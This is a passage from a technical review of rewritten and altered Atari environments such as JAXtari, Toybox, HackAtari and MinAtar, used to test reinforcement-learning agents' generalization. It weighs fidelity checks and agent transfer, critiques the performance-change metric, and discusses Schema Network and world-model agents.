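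4. The developers train PPO agents in both versions with the same settings and compare how they learn.

The developers illustrate this with Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping across ice floes. The player can reverse the direction of a row of floes, but loses one block from the igloo each time. In the second stage, they found undocumented code that let the player reverse floes without losing a block once the igloo was complete. Someone then played the original and confirmed that it works the same way.

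This process is good at catching missing rules and invented ones, but less good at finding behaviour in the original that appears in neither the manuals nor the new code. A person may notice such behaviour during play, or it may affect how agents learn, but no stage tests for it systematically. The specification can also repeat mistakes from a manual, such as the extra row of bricks in the Breakout manual.

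For the fourth stage, Delfosse and colleagues report learning curves for 15 games, with three seeds per game and 10 million training steps. PPO agents that learned from pixels had similar curves in JAXtari and the ALE, and their final scores were of the same order of magnitude. The same order of magnitude is a loose criterion, since final scores of 300 and 900 would meet it.

The curves are also least informative for games that agents can't learn. Delfosse and colleagues count it as a success that agents find Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are very rare, as hard in JAXtari as in the ALE. But an agent that never finds a reward produces a flat curve in any game, so two flat curves are little evidence that the games match.

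Agents found the same shortcuts in both versions of Kangaroo and Bank Heist, which is better evidence of fidelity. An agent can exploit a shortcut only if the rules allow it, so JAXtari must have reproduced at least some of the details that shape what agents learn.

Delfosse and colleagues warn that JAXtari may differ from the emulator in timing, collisions and rare situations, and they don't claim it can replace the emulator where exactness matters. JAXtari also generates random numbers differently from the console and calculates positions with decimal fractions where the console uses discrete counters. A tiny difference in a ball's position can change which brick it hits, and the two games may then develop quite differently.

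### Toybox and JAXtari compared

Delfosse and colleagues don't mention Toybox in their discussion of related work, although its developers had set out years earlier to build editable Atari games for testing agents. The two systems have different strengths.

| | Toybox | JAXtari |
|---|---|---|
| Games | 3 | 45 |
| Hardware | Ordinary processor | Graphics processor |
| Typical alteration | Edit one situation, then let play continue | Choose or write a change that lasts all game |
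| Agents compared with the ALE | 3 algorithms, 10 seeds, 3 games | 1 algorithm, 3 seeds, 15 games |
| Checks on the rules | Matched action sequences, comments from players | Four-stage validation |
| Tests on Amidar | Enemy movement and starting positions | No ready-made alterations yet |

JAXtari covers many more games than Toybox and has a more systematic check of its rules, but Toybox has more evidence per game about how agents learn. One of Toybox's ten ACKTR agents failed almost completely at Breakout. If a tenth of training runs fail like this, a comparison with three seeds would miss the problem 73 percent of the time ($0.9^3 \approx 0.73$). The JAXtari comparison also used only PPO, so it can't show whether algorithms rank in the same order as in the ALE.

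The typical alterations in JAXtari and Toybox suit different questions. Most of JAXtari's ready-made changes apply throughout the game, which makes them convenient for measuring how much an agent's score drops. Toybox's tests usually set up a particular moment, such as a wall with a nearly finished tunnel, and check what the agent does next. JAXtari could also run tests of this kind, with many more agents per test because it is faster, but someone would first have to write them.

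### Keeping the original game

Experimenters can also alter the game without rewriting it. In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) made 50 variations on 16 ALE games by overwriting bytes of memory as the emulator ran. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, writing the same number into the bytes that control the cars makes them all drive at the same speed.

Finding the right memory cell can be tricky. Pong stores the position of the opponent's paddle in cells 21 and 50, but the game overwrites any change to cell 50 at the next step, so the experimenter has to change cell 21. Some alterations also need extra code. To make the opponent stand still after it returns the ball, HackAtari tracks which way the ball is moving and keeps restoring the paddle's old position until the player hits the ball back.

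HackAtari runs the original game code apart from its edits, so there are no rewritten rules to check for accuracy. But it can't change anything that isn't stored in memory, such as the ladders in Kangaroo. JAXtari's modifications can centre the ladders, mirror their positions or add a fourth to each level. Experimenters can use these to test whether an agent climbs ladders wherever they are or only goes to the usual places.

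Many original Atari cartridges also let players choose between modes and difficulty levels, and the ALE gives researchers access to these settings. In one Breakout mode, the bricks are invisible except for a brief flash when the ball hits them. In *Introducing the ALE 0.6*, Bellemare suggests training an agent in one mode and testing it in the others. This keeps the original program and its designers' rules, but limits researchers to the variations the designers included. JAXtari leaves out these modes and relies on its own modifications.

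### Simpler games and new ones

*MinAtar* (Young and Tian, 2019) moves further from the originals, with miniature versions of Breakout, Space Invaders, Seaquest, Freeway and Asterix on a 10 by 10 grid. Each kind of object has its own layer that marks the squares it occupies, so the agent doesn't have to interpret a picture. Learning these games took so much less computation that Young and Tian could train 30 agents with different seeds for each combination of algorithm and game.

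MinAtar keeps the general mechanics of each game but drops some of the details that intervention tests need. Its Space Invaders has no shields, and its Breakout has three rows of bricks and a ball that moves only diagonally. Such a ball can't travel up a gap one column wide, so the usual tunnel test would make no sense.

Yet MinAtar is useful for comparing algorithms. *Revisiting Rainbow* (2020) used it to measure the effect of several extensions to DQN. *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) describes it as a good place to reproduce ablations from the ALE, which are experiments that remove one part of an algorithm to see what it contributes. If games as different as MinAtar's and the ALE's can lead to similar conclusions about algorithms, similar rankings in Toybox and the ALE are weak evidence that the games match in detail.

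*Meta Arcade* (Staley, Ashcraft and colleagues, 2021) introduces 24 new games instead of copying Atari's, and builds them from shared parts such as paddles, balls and blocks. A text file defines each game, and an experimenter can change almost any value in it or have the program draw a new value for every episode. The experimenter can also turn one game gradually into another over many episodes if the two games' files have the same entries.

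This gives experimenters a lot of control, but they can't compare their scores with published Atari results. In Meta Arcade's version of Breakout, for example, a player loses 100 points for missing the ball, so one who clears 19 of 20 blocks and then misses ends with −5. The games also lack the independence that made Atari attractive to researchers. Staley and colleagues adjusted several of them after seeing how well PPO learned, which could favour PPO over other algorithms.

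The table summarizes the choices.

| Approach | What the experimenter can change | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| ALE game modes | Settings that the designers included | No variations of the researcher's own |
| HackAtari | Values in the console's memory | Can't alter anything stored elsewhere |
| Toybox and JAXtari | State, rules and images | No guarantee that the game matches the original |
| MinAtar | State and rules of a simplified game | Loses the original images and some mechanics |
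| Meta Arcade | Nearly every part of a new game | No direct comparison with Atari results |

### Can agents move between versions?

If agents trained in the ALE could play equally well in a rewritten game, researchers could test them there directly. Delfosse and colleagues say that trained agents don't transfer between independently written simulators, because small differences in the code or the random numbers disrupt them. They offer this as a reason for aiming at learning parity rather than as an experimental result, so it is unclear how much an agent's score would fall.

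Trained agents can transfer between a game and its reimplementation when the two match closely enough. Karten and colleagues had a coding agent translate five environments into faster programs, then ran trained agents in both versions. In a Pong game written for research, agents trained in the old version averaged 28.04 points there and 28.01 in the new one. Agents trained in the new version averaged 28.23 there and 28.22 in the old one.

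Not all of the five cases are as clear. In one, agents trained to control a simulated cheetah in the new version averaged 1,026 points there and 1,133 in the version used for comparison. Karten and colleagues count these results as equivalent, but the gap of 107 is larger than the margin of 100 they had set.

These translations had an advantage over Atari rewrites because the coding agent could read the source code of a reference version and test each part separately. For the cheetah, the agent needed five attempts to produce a correct translation when it had tests of the separate parts, but hadn't produced one after 42 attempts when it could only compare whole episodes.

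People who rewrite Atari games can make the same moves in the emulator and in their own version and compare the output, as Tosch and colleagues did with screenshots, so a closer match than today's may be possible. Delfosse and colleagues decided against exact emulation because reproducing the console's timing would slow the games on graphics processors and make the rules harder to edit.

Even successful transfer wouldn't show how well a rewrite handles edited states. Karten and colleagues point out that a stronger agent may reach states that weaker ones never visit, and reveal differences that earlier tests missed. But an experimenter who fills an Amidar segment before play begins creates a state that no agent can reach, however strong.

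### From a rewritten game to the original

The argument from a rewrite to the original needs an additional premise:

1. Agents trained in the rewrite respond to an edit in a certain way.
2. Agents trained by the same method in the original would respond similarly to the same edit.
3. The finding therefore also holds for agents trained in the original.

Learning parity only weakly supports the second premise. The taxi networks and the measurements of interventional robustness showed that agents can do well on the same ordinary task yet respond very differently to a change. Similar scores in two versions of a game therefore can't establish that agents would respond similarly to changes in both.

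Experiments on the original games provide better evidence. In their HackAtari paper, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on ordinary ALE games and tested them on altered ones. In Pong, where scores run from −21 to 21, the agents averaged 16.0 points in the ordinary game and −12.6 when the opponent stood still after returning the ball. Agents trained against this opponent averaged 18.1, so it wasn't too hard to beat.

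Removing the shields from Space Invaders lowered the agents' average score from 724 to 496. Agents that trained without shields averaged 1,181, so the drop wasn't due to a lack of points to win. Both results show that agents trained in the original games can do badly after changes that another agent can learn to handle. So the general finding that agents with high scores can have narrow policies doesn't depend on reimplementing the games.

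More specific findings vary in how much support they have:

- Amidar agents' collapse in unfamiliar positions is well supported, because Wang and colleagues found it in the original game too.
- The endless loops in Breakout also occur in the original, as Zahavy and colleagues observed.
- There is some support for the idea that Breakout agents dig tunnels only in a favourite place. Zahavy and colleagues' agent always dug on the left, but they didn't test it with a nearly finished tunnel elsewhere.
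- It is less certain that Breakout agents trained in the original would cope with unfamiliar launch angles, because of Toybox's added randomness.
- The exact size of an effect, such as the loss of about nine tenths of the reward after filling one Amidar segment, may well be different in the original.

Some conclusions don't need the second premise. A critic of the tunnelling claim can use the Breakout agent that averaged 777 points as a counterexample for the original game too, assuming only that the two games reward tunnels in much the same way.

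Memory editing could help check findings from the rewrites. The original Breakout stores its remaining bricks in memory, so an experimenter could create a nearly finished tunnel by editing that memory and then test agents trained in the ALE. This would take more work than in Toybox, but it would rule out the rewrite as the cause of the result.

HackAtari and JAXtari also share several alterations, including the motionless Pong opponent, a drifting ball in Breakout and the removal of Kangaroo's monkeys. Researchers could train agents in both versions of each game with the same settings and compare how much each alteration lowers their scores. This would test the second premise directly, particularly if they used enough seeds to separate differences between the games from differences between training runs.

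## Measuring the loss in altered games and comparing kinds of agent

Researchers need a common scale to compare losses across games. A loss of 300 points, for example, would be large in Breakout but impossible in Pong, where scores run only from −21 to 21. Delfosse and colleagues use performance change (PC), a measure from Blüml and colleagues that compares an agent's lead over random play in the altered game with its lead in the original.

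### Performance change

Let $S_{\text{org}}$ and $S_{\text{alt}}$ be the agent's average scores in the original and altered games, and $Z_{\text{org}}$ and $Z_{\text{alt}}$ the scores of an agent that moves at random. Then

$$PC = \frac{(S_{\text{alt}} - Z_{\text{alt}}) - (S_{\text{org}} - Z_{\text{org}})}{|S_{\text{org}} - Z_{\text{org}}|}$$

Suppose a Breakout agent scores 400 in the original game, where random play scores 2, and 50 in an altered game, where random play scores 4. Its lead over random play falls from 398 to 46, so

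$$PC = \frac{46 - 398}{398} \approx -0.88$$

The agent has lost 88 percent of its lead. A PC of 0 means the lead is unchanged, −1 means the agent now does no better than random play, and +1 means its lead has doubled. An agent that does worse than random play in the altered game can score below −1.

The correction matters when an alteration makes it easier to score points by luck. If random play rises from 150 to 300 points while the agent stays at 700, its lead over random play shrinks from 550 to 400, and PC is about −0.27.

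PC is useful only when the agent starts with a sizeable lead over random play, because that lead is the denominator. An agent that never finds a reward in Montezuma's Revenge scores the same as random play, so its PC is undefined. An agent with a tiny lead can get a huge PC from a trivial change in score.

### A perfect agent with a PC of −0.5

Suppose an experimenter removes nine of the 18 columns from both of Breakout's walls. A perfect agent that used to score 864 now scores 432, which is all there is to win. If random play scores 2 in the original game and 1 in the altered one,

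$$PC = \frac{431 - 862}{862} = -0.5$$

The agent appears to have lost half its ability, even though it has made no mistakes. Subtracting the score of random play doesn't help, because a random player wins so few points in either game. PC accounts for the points an agent could get without skill but not for the maximum possible score.

Changing the number of lives has a similar effect. An agent that scores the same number of points on each of three lives will have a PC of about −0.67 if the experimenter gives it only one life. Extra lives have the opposite effect and can hide a real failure, because an agent that plays much worse on each life may still reach its old total score.

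Blüml and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem. They had no standard scale for the difficulty of their altered games, which they write can make a drop in performance hard to interpret.

### Comparing with an agent trained on the altered game

One remedy is to train a reference agent on the altered game, as Witty and colleagues did with their benchmark agents in Amidar. If its score is $S_{\text{ref}}$, the experimenter can calculate

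$$\frac{S_{\text{alt}} - Z_{\text{alt}}}{S_{\text{ref}} - Z_{\text{alt}}} - 1$$

Suppose the reference agent learns to clear the half-walls and scores 432. The perfect agent's result is then 0, as it should be. A weaker agent that handles the gaps badly and scores 216 gets about −0.5. If that agent had also scored 864 in the original game, its PC would be −0.75, which reflects both the missing bricks and the bad play.

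If the reference agent trained badly, like the Amidar benchmark for removed enemies, and reached only 108 points, the weaker agent's result would be about +1, as though it played twice as well as necessary.

Training reference agents also takes much more computation than testing existing agents. JAXtari's list contains about 190 alterations for the 15 games that Delfosse and colleagues used to evaluate agents. Training three reference agents for each alteration would take roughly 300 hours on one graphics processor, at JAXtari's average of 32 minutes per 100 million steps. Testing the existing agents on the altered games took 2 hours.

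Human scores can also serve as a reference. Blüml and colleagues had more than 120 people practise an original game for 10 to 15 minutes, play it for another 15, and then play an altered version for 15. If people keep up their scores, the altered game probably isn't much harder. But everyone played the altered version last, so practice could have hidden any added difficulty, and tiredness could have made an easy version look hard.

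### PPO agents in JAXtari's altered games

Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on unmodified versions of their 15 games, with three seeds per game and 10 million steps. They then tested the agents on altered versions without retraining them. Each agent played ten games per alteration and always took the action its policy rated most probable.

PC was negative for most combinations of game and alteration, and improvements were rare. Agents that learned from pixels did badly in several games even when the alteration made the game simpler or only swapped the pictures of the objects. The absolute PC, which ignores whether a score rose or fell, stayed well above zero. The researchers took this to mean that the drops were "consistent collapses".

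The negative values support the claim that alterations usually lowered scores. The absolute values add less, because random variation alone makes them positive. The Breakout group described earlier averaged 209 points with a standard deviation of about 100. If an agent with similar scores played ten games in each version and the alteration had no effect, its absolute PC would still be about 0.17 on average. Absolute PC is informative only if researchers compare it with the value they get from testing the original game twice.

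Delfosse and colleagues summarize results with the interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values and averages the rest. This keeps one extreme score from dominating, but it can also hide a serious weakness. If an agent collapsed under two of ten alterations and played normally under the other eight, the interquartile mean of its ten PC values would be 0.

JAXtari's alterations for Breakout avoid the problem of missing points, because all eight leave the bricks in place and a perfect score is still 864. They differ in difficulty, however:

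- Three change the colour of the ball, the bricks or the paddle. The best moves stay the same, so a clear drop is a failure to cope with a new appearance. The agents receive greyscale images, so they can detect a new colour only if its brightness differs.
- One makes the paddle much bigger. The ball should be easier to catch, so a low score would be hard to excuse.
- A tiny paddle and a ball that always moves at top speed make the game harder. Even an agent that adjusted sensibly might lose points.
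- Two change the ball's path, by making it drift to the right or by pulling it downwards. The agent has to aim for a different place than it learned to.

Halving the speed of the cars in Freeway should also make the game easier, because the chicken has more time to cross between them and each crossing is still worth one point. An agent that has memorized when to set off, instead of watching the cars, could still do worse.

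### Alterations that change the score by themselves

In some of JAXtari's other altered games, the score can change a lot even if the agent plays exactly as before.

| Game | Alteration | Likely effect on the score of an agent that plays as before |
|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | Unlimited oxygen | Rises if the agent used to suffocate |
| Seaquest | No enemies | Falls, because there is nothing to shoot |
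| Phoenix | 99 lives | Rises, because the game lasts longer |
| Beam Rider | One life and no extra lives | Falls, because the game is shorter |
| Phoenix | Penalty of 50 points per shot | Falls with every shot |
| Pong | Bonus of 2 points for speeding up the ball | Rises |

The Seaquest alterations show why "easier" is too imprecise. Both make it easier to survive, but removing the enemies also removes a source of points. An agent that never learned to surface for air might improve greatly with unlimited oxygen, and its PC would be positive because that weakness no longer matters.

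Changes to the reward are the least informative of these tests, because they don't affect how a trained agent plays. If a Phoenix agent earns 2,000 points and fires 20 shots, the penalty for shooting halves its total, and PC is about −0.5. This result shows how much the old policy loses under the new rule, but not whether the agent would have stopped shooting if it had been trained with the penalty. Reward changes are more useful when agents are retrained, because the new reward can then affect what they learn.

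Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications aren't meaningful tests of generalization because they change the goal, the difficulty or the best policy, which makes scores hard to compare. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, movement and reward separately, and distinguishing simpler games from harder ones. They don't make these distinctions in their finding that most alterations lowered scores, so the share of negative score changes isn't an estimate of how often agents fail.

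### A planner for Breakout

In most of the experiments so far, the agents learned to map images directly to actions. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company Vicarious, describes an agent that instead learns how the objects in a game affect one another and uses that knowledge to plan its moves. The researchers tested it on a version of Breakout built for the purpose, with several altered layouts.

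A Schema Network receives a list of objects, or parts of objects, with true-or-false attributes such as "part of the paddle". It learns rules, called schemas, that predict an attribute or a reward one step ahead from the attributes of nearby objects and the player's action. One rule might predict a reward whenever the ball touches a brick of a certain colour. The network predicts an event if all the conditions of at least one rule are met:

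$$\hat y = \bigvee_k \; \bigwedge_{i \in C_k} x_i$$

Here $x_i$ is a fact about the current situation, $C_k$ is the set of conditions in rule $k$, $\bigwedge$ means "and", and $\bigvee$ means "or". The learning algorithm adds rules one at a time. Each new rule must predict some events that the existing rules don't, without making any false predictions on the training data. The algorithm then removes any conditions that the rule doesn't need.

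The agent chooses its moves by looking for the earliest reward that seems reachable and working backwards to the actions that would produce it. It also tries to avoid penalties, such as the one for losing the ball. Its rules describe what happens when objects are close together, wherever they are on the screen, so if an experimenter moves a wall, the rules still hold and the agent only needs a new plan.

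Kansky and colleagues compared this agent with A3C, the algorithm that A2C is based on. One version of A3C received only the image, and another also received layers marking the shapes in the image and the parts of the paddle. The table gives average scores in four altered games that the agents had not trained on.

| Altered game | A3C, image only | A3C, image and objects | Schema Network |
|---|---|---|---|
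| Paddle a few pixels higher | 0.60 | 11.10 | 41.42 |
| Extra wall in the middle of the screen | 9.55 | 8.00 | 35.22 |
| Group of bricks that moves when hit | 6.83 | 6.88 | 21.38 |
| Three balls and no bricks | −39.35 | −17.52 | −0.11 |

The Schema Network had trained on 100,000 frames of a smaller version of Breakout. It averaged 36.33 in the standard game, and the raised paddle and the extra wall barely changed its score. Kansky and colleagues also tested Progressive Networks, an extension of A3C designed to carry skills from one task to the next. These needed considerable further training to cope with the extra wall, while the Schema Network needed none.

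PC can also mislead in the three-ball game, which has no bricks to score from. A perfect player would keep all three balls in play and finish with 0, so the Schema Network's score of −0.11 is almost perfect. Yet without the correction for random play, its PC would be about −1.0, which looks like complete failure. The correction would help, because random play would presumably lose many balls, but Kansky and colleagues give no scores for random play.

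### What A3C's low scores can show

Kansky and colleagues concluded that moving the paddle slightly was enough to confuse A3C, but they don't report how the same A3C agents scored in standard Breakout. Without that score, nobody can calculate PC or tell whether the agents got worse or had never played well. The agents had trained on only 200,000 frames, whereas JAXtari's PPO agents trained for 10 million steps. However, the researchers' averaging favoured A3C, because they used only its best two of five runs but all five runs of their own method.

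Another of their tests is less open to this objection, because they trained both kinds of agent until neither was still improving. Hitting a brick added a point if it was one of six colours and subtracted a point if it was one of two others. In training, the colours were mixed at random. In the test, the good bricks were on one side of the wall and the bad ones on the other, so an agent that understood the colours should have aimed for the good side. The Schema Network did, and averaged 5.77 points. A3C showed no preference, averaging −3.80 from the image alone and 1.55 with the extra layers. This test resembles one of Toybox's behavioural requirements, since the layout gives a competent agent a clear reason to aim in one direction.

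A more serious objection is that the planner was given the objects. Kansky and colleagues assumed that a vision system had already found and labelled every part of every object without error. A3C had to learn to interpret the picture, which is a large part of the difficulty for most Atari agents. The second version of A3C partly answers the objection, because it received much of the same information. The extra layers helped it with the raised paddle and the three balls but not with the extra wall or the moving target, so knowing where the objects are was not enough.

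The comparison still can't show which part of the Schema Network's design made the difference, because the network differs from A3C in how it represents objects, what it learns about them and its ability to plan. Its successes also came in a deterministic game where it could observe everything that mattered.

A cleaner experiment would train the same algorithm twice, once on pixels and once on objects, and then test both agents in the same altered games. Blüml and colleagues tested people and agents in 15 games altered by editing emulator memory. People's scores rose in 13 of the games. Agents that received object information generally lost less performance than pixel-based PPO, but they still did badly after most changes to the gameplay.

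Changing colours isn't a fair way to compare agents that receive images with agents that receive a list of objects. If the list leaves out colour, recolouring the bricks doesn't change the object-based agent's input, so we can't infer from its steady score what it has learned. Moving a ladder or changing how a ball travels tests both kinds of agent. JAXtari suits such a comparison because it provides both kinds of input. Delfosse and colleagues chose the size of the object-based network so that its first layer has about as many adjustable weights as the image-processing layers it replaces.

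### World models and language models

A world model is a learned simulation of a game that an agent can use to predict the results of its actions. There appear to be no published tests from 2025 or 2026 of world-model or language-model agents on altered games in Toybox, JAXtari or another Atari reimplementation. Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues (2025) came closest in *PoE-World*, but they built their altered games from copies of the emulated originals. They made a version of Pong with three balls and three opponents by overlaying three running games and keeping the player's paddle in the same place in each. They also stacked sections of a room from Montezuma's Revenge to make a new room with more ladders to climb and more skulls to jump over.

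Their agent uses a language model to write hundreds of short programs, each of which predicts one aspect of the game. One program might predict that a player who touches a skull dies. The system combines the predictions by multiplying their probabilities, with a weight $\theta_i$ for each program:

$$p(\text{next state} \mid \text{history}) \propto \prod_i p_i(\text{next state} \mid \text{history})^{\theta_i}$$

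A program that makes no prediction about an object gives every outcome the same probability, so it doesn't affect the result. The system fits the weights to recorded play and deletes programs whose weights are close to zero. A planner then uses the combined model to look for a sequence of moves that reaches a goal.

The table gives average Pong scores and the PC calculated from them. The world-model agent began with a demonstration of fewer than 1,000 frames from the ordinary game and could then practise for up to 3,000 steps. PPO trained for 20 million steps in the ordinary game, then trained further in the altered one. The results therefore measure how well each agent adapted, not how it played without retraining.

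| Agent | Ordinary Pong | Altered Pong | PC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | −20.67 | −20.00 | |
| Language model choosing each move | −20.00 | −20.67 | −2.0 |
| World model with planner | −12.33 | −13.67 | −0.24 |
| PPO | 17.00 | 1.33 | −0.43 |

The world-model agent had the best PC, but PPO still scored 15 points higher in the altered game. PC measures how much of its own lead an agent keeps, so a weak agent whose score holds steady can get a better PC than a strong agent whose score falls. Comparisons between kinds of agent therefore need the scores as well as PC.

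The language model's PC of −2.0 is meaningless. Its score changed by less than a point, but its lead over random play in ordinary Pong was only 0.67. The model could hardly play the game, so the test can't measure how it reacts to an alteration. The result is also a poor guide to current language models, which far surpass the one tested, GPT-4o from 2024.

Montezuma's Revenge gives better evidence for the world model. PPO never scored in either version. The planner reached the key in five of nine attempts in the original room and four of nine in the new one, although its demonstration contained no reward. Like the Schema Network, the planner received a list of objects instead of pixels. The researchers tested only two games because they had to correct the object detector by hand for each one.

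They also measured the model's predictions separately from its play. On 1,000 frames produced by random moves, it correctly predicted 76 percent of the attributes of moving objects in Montezuma's Revenge and 83 percent in the altered version. This measurement avoids the main weakness of PC because it doesn't depend on how many points are available. It would also be easy to make in a rewritten game, where an experimenter could edit the state and compare the model's prediction of the next state with the one the game computes.
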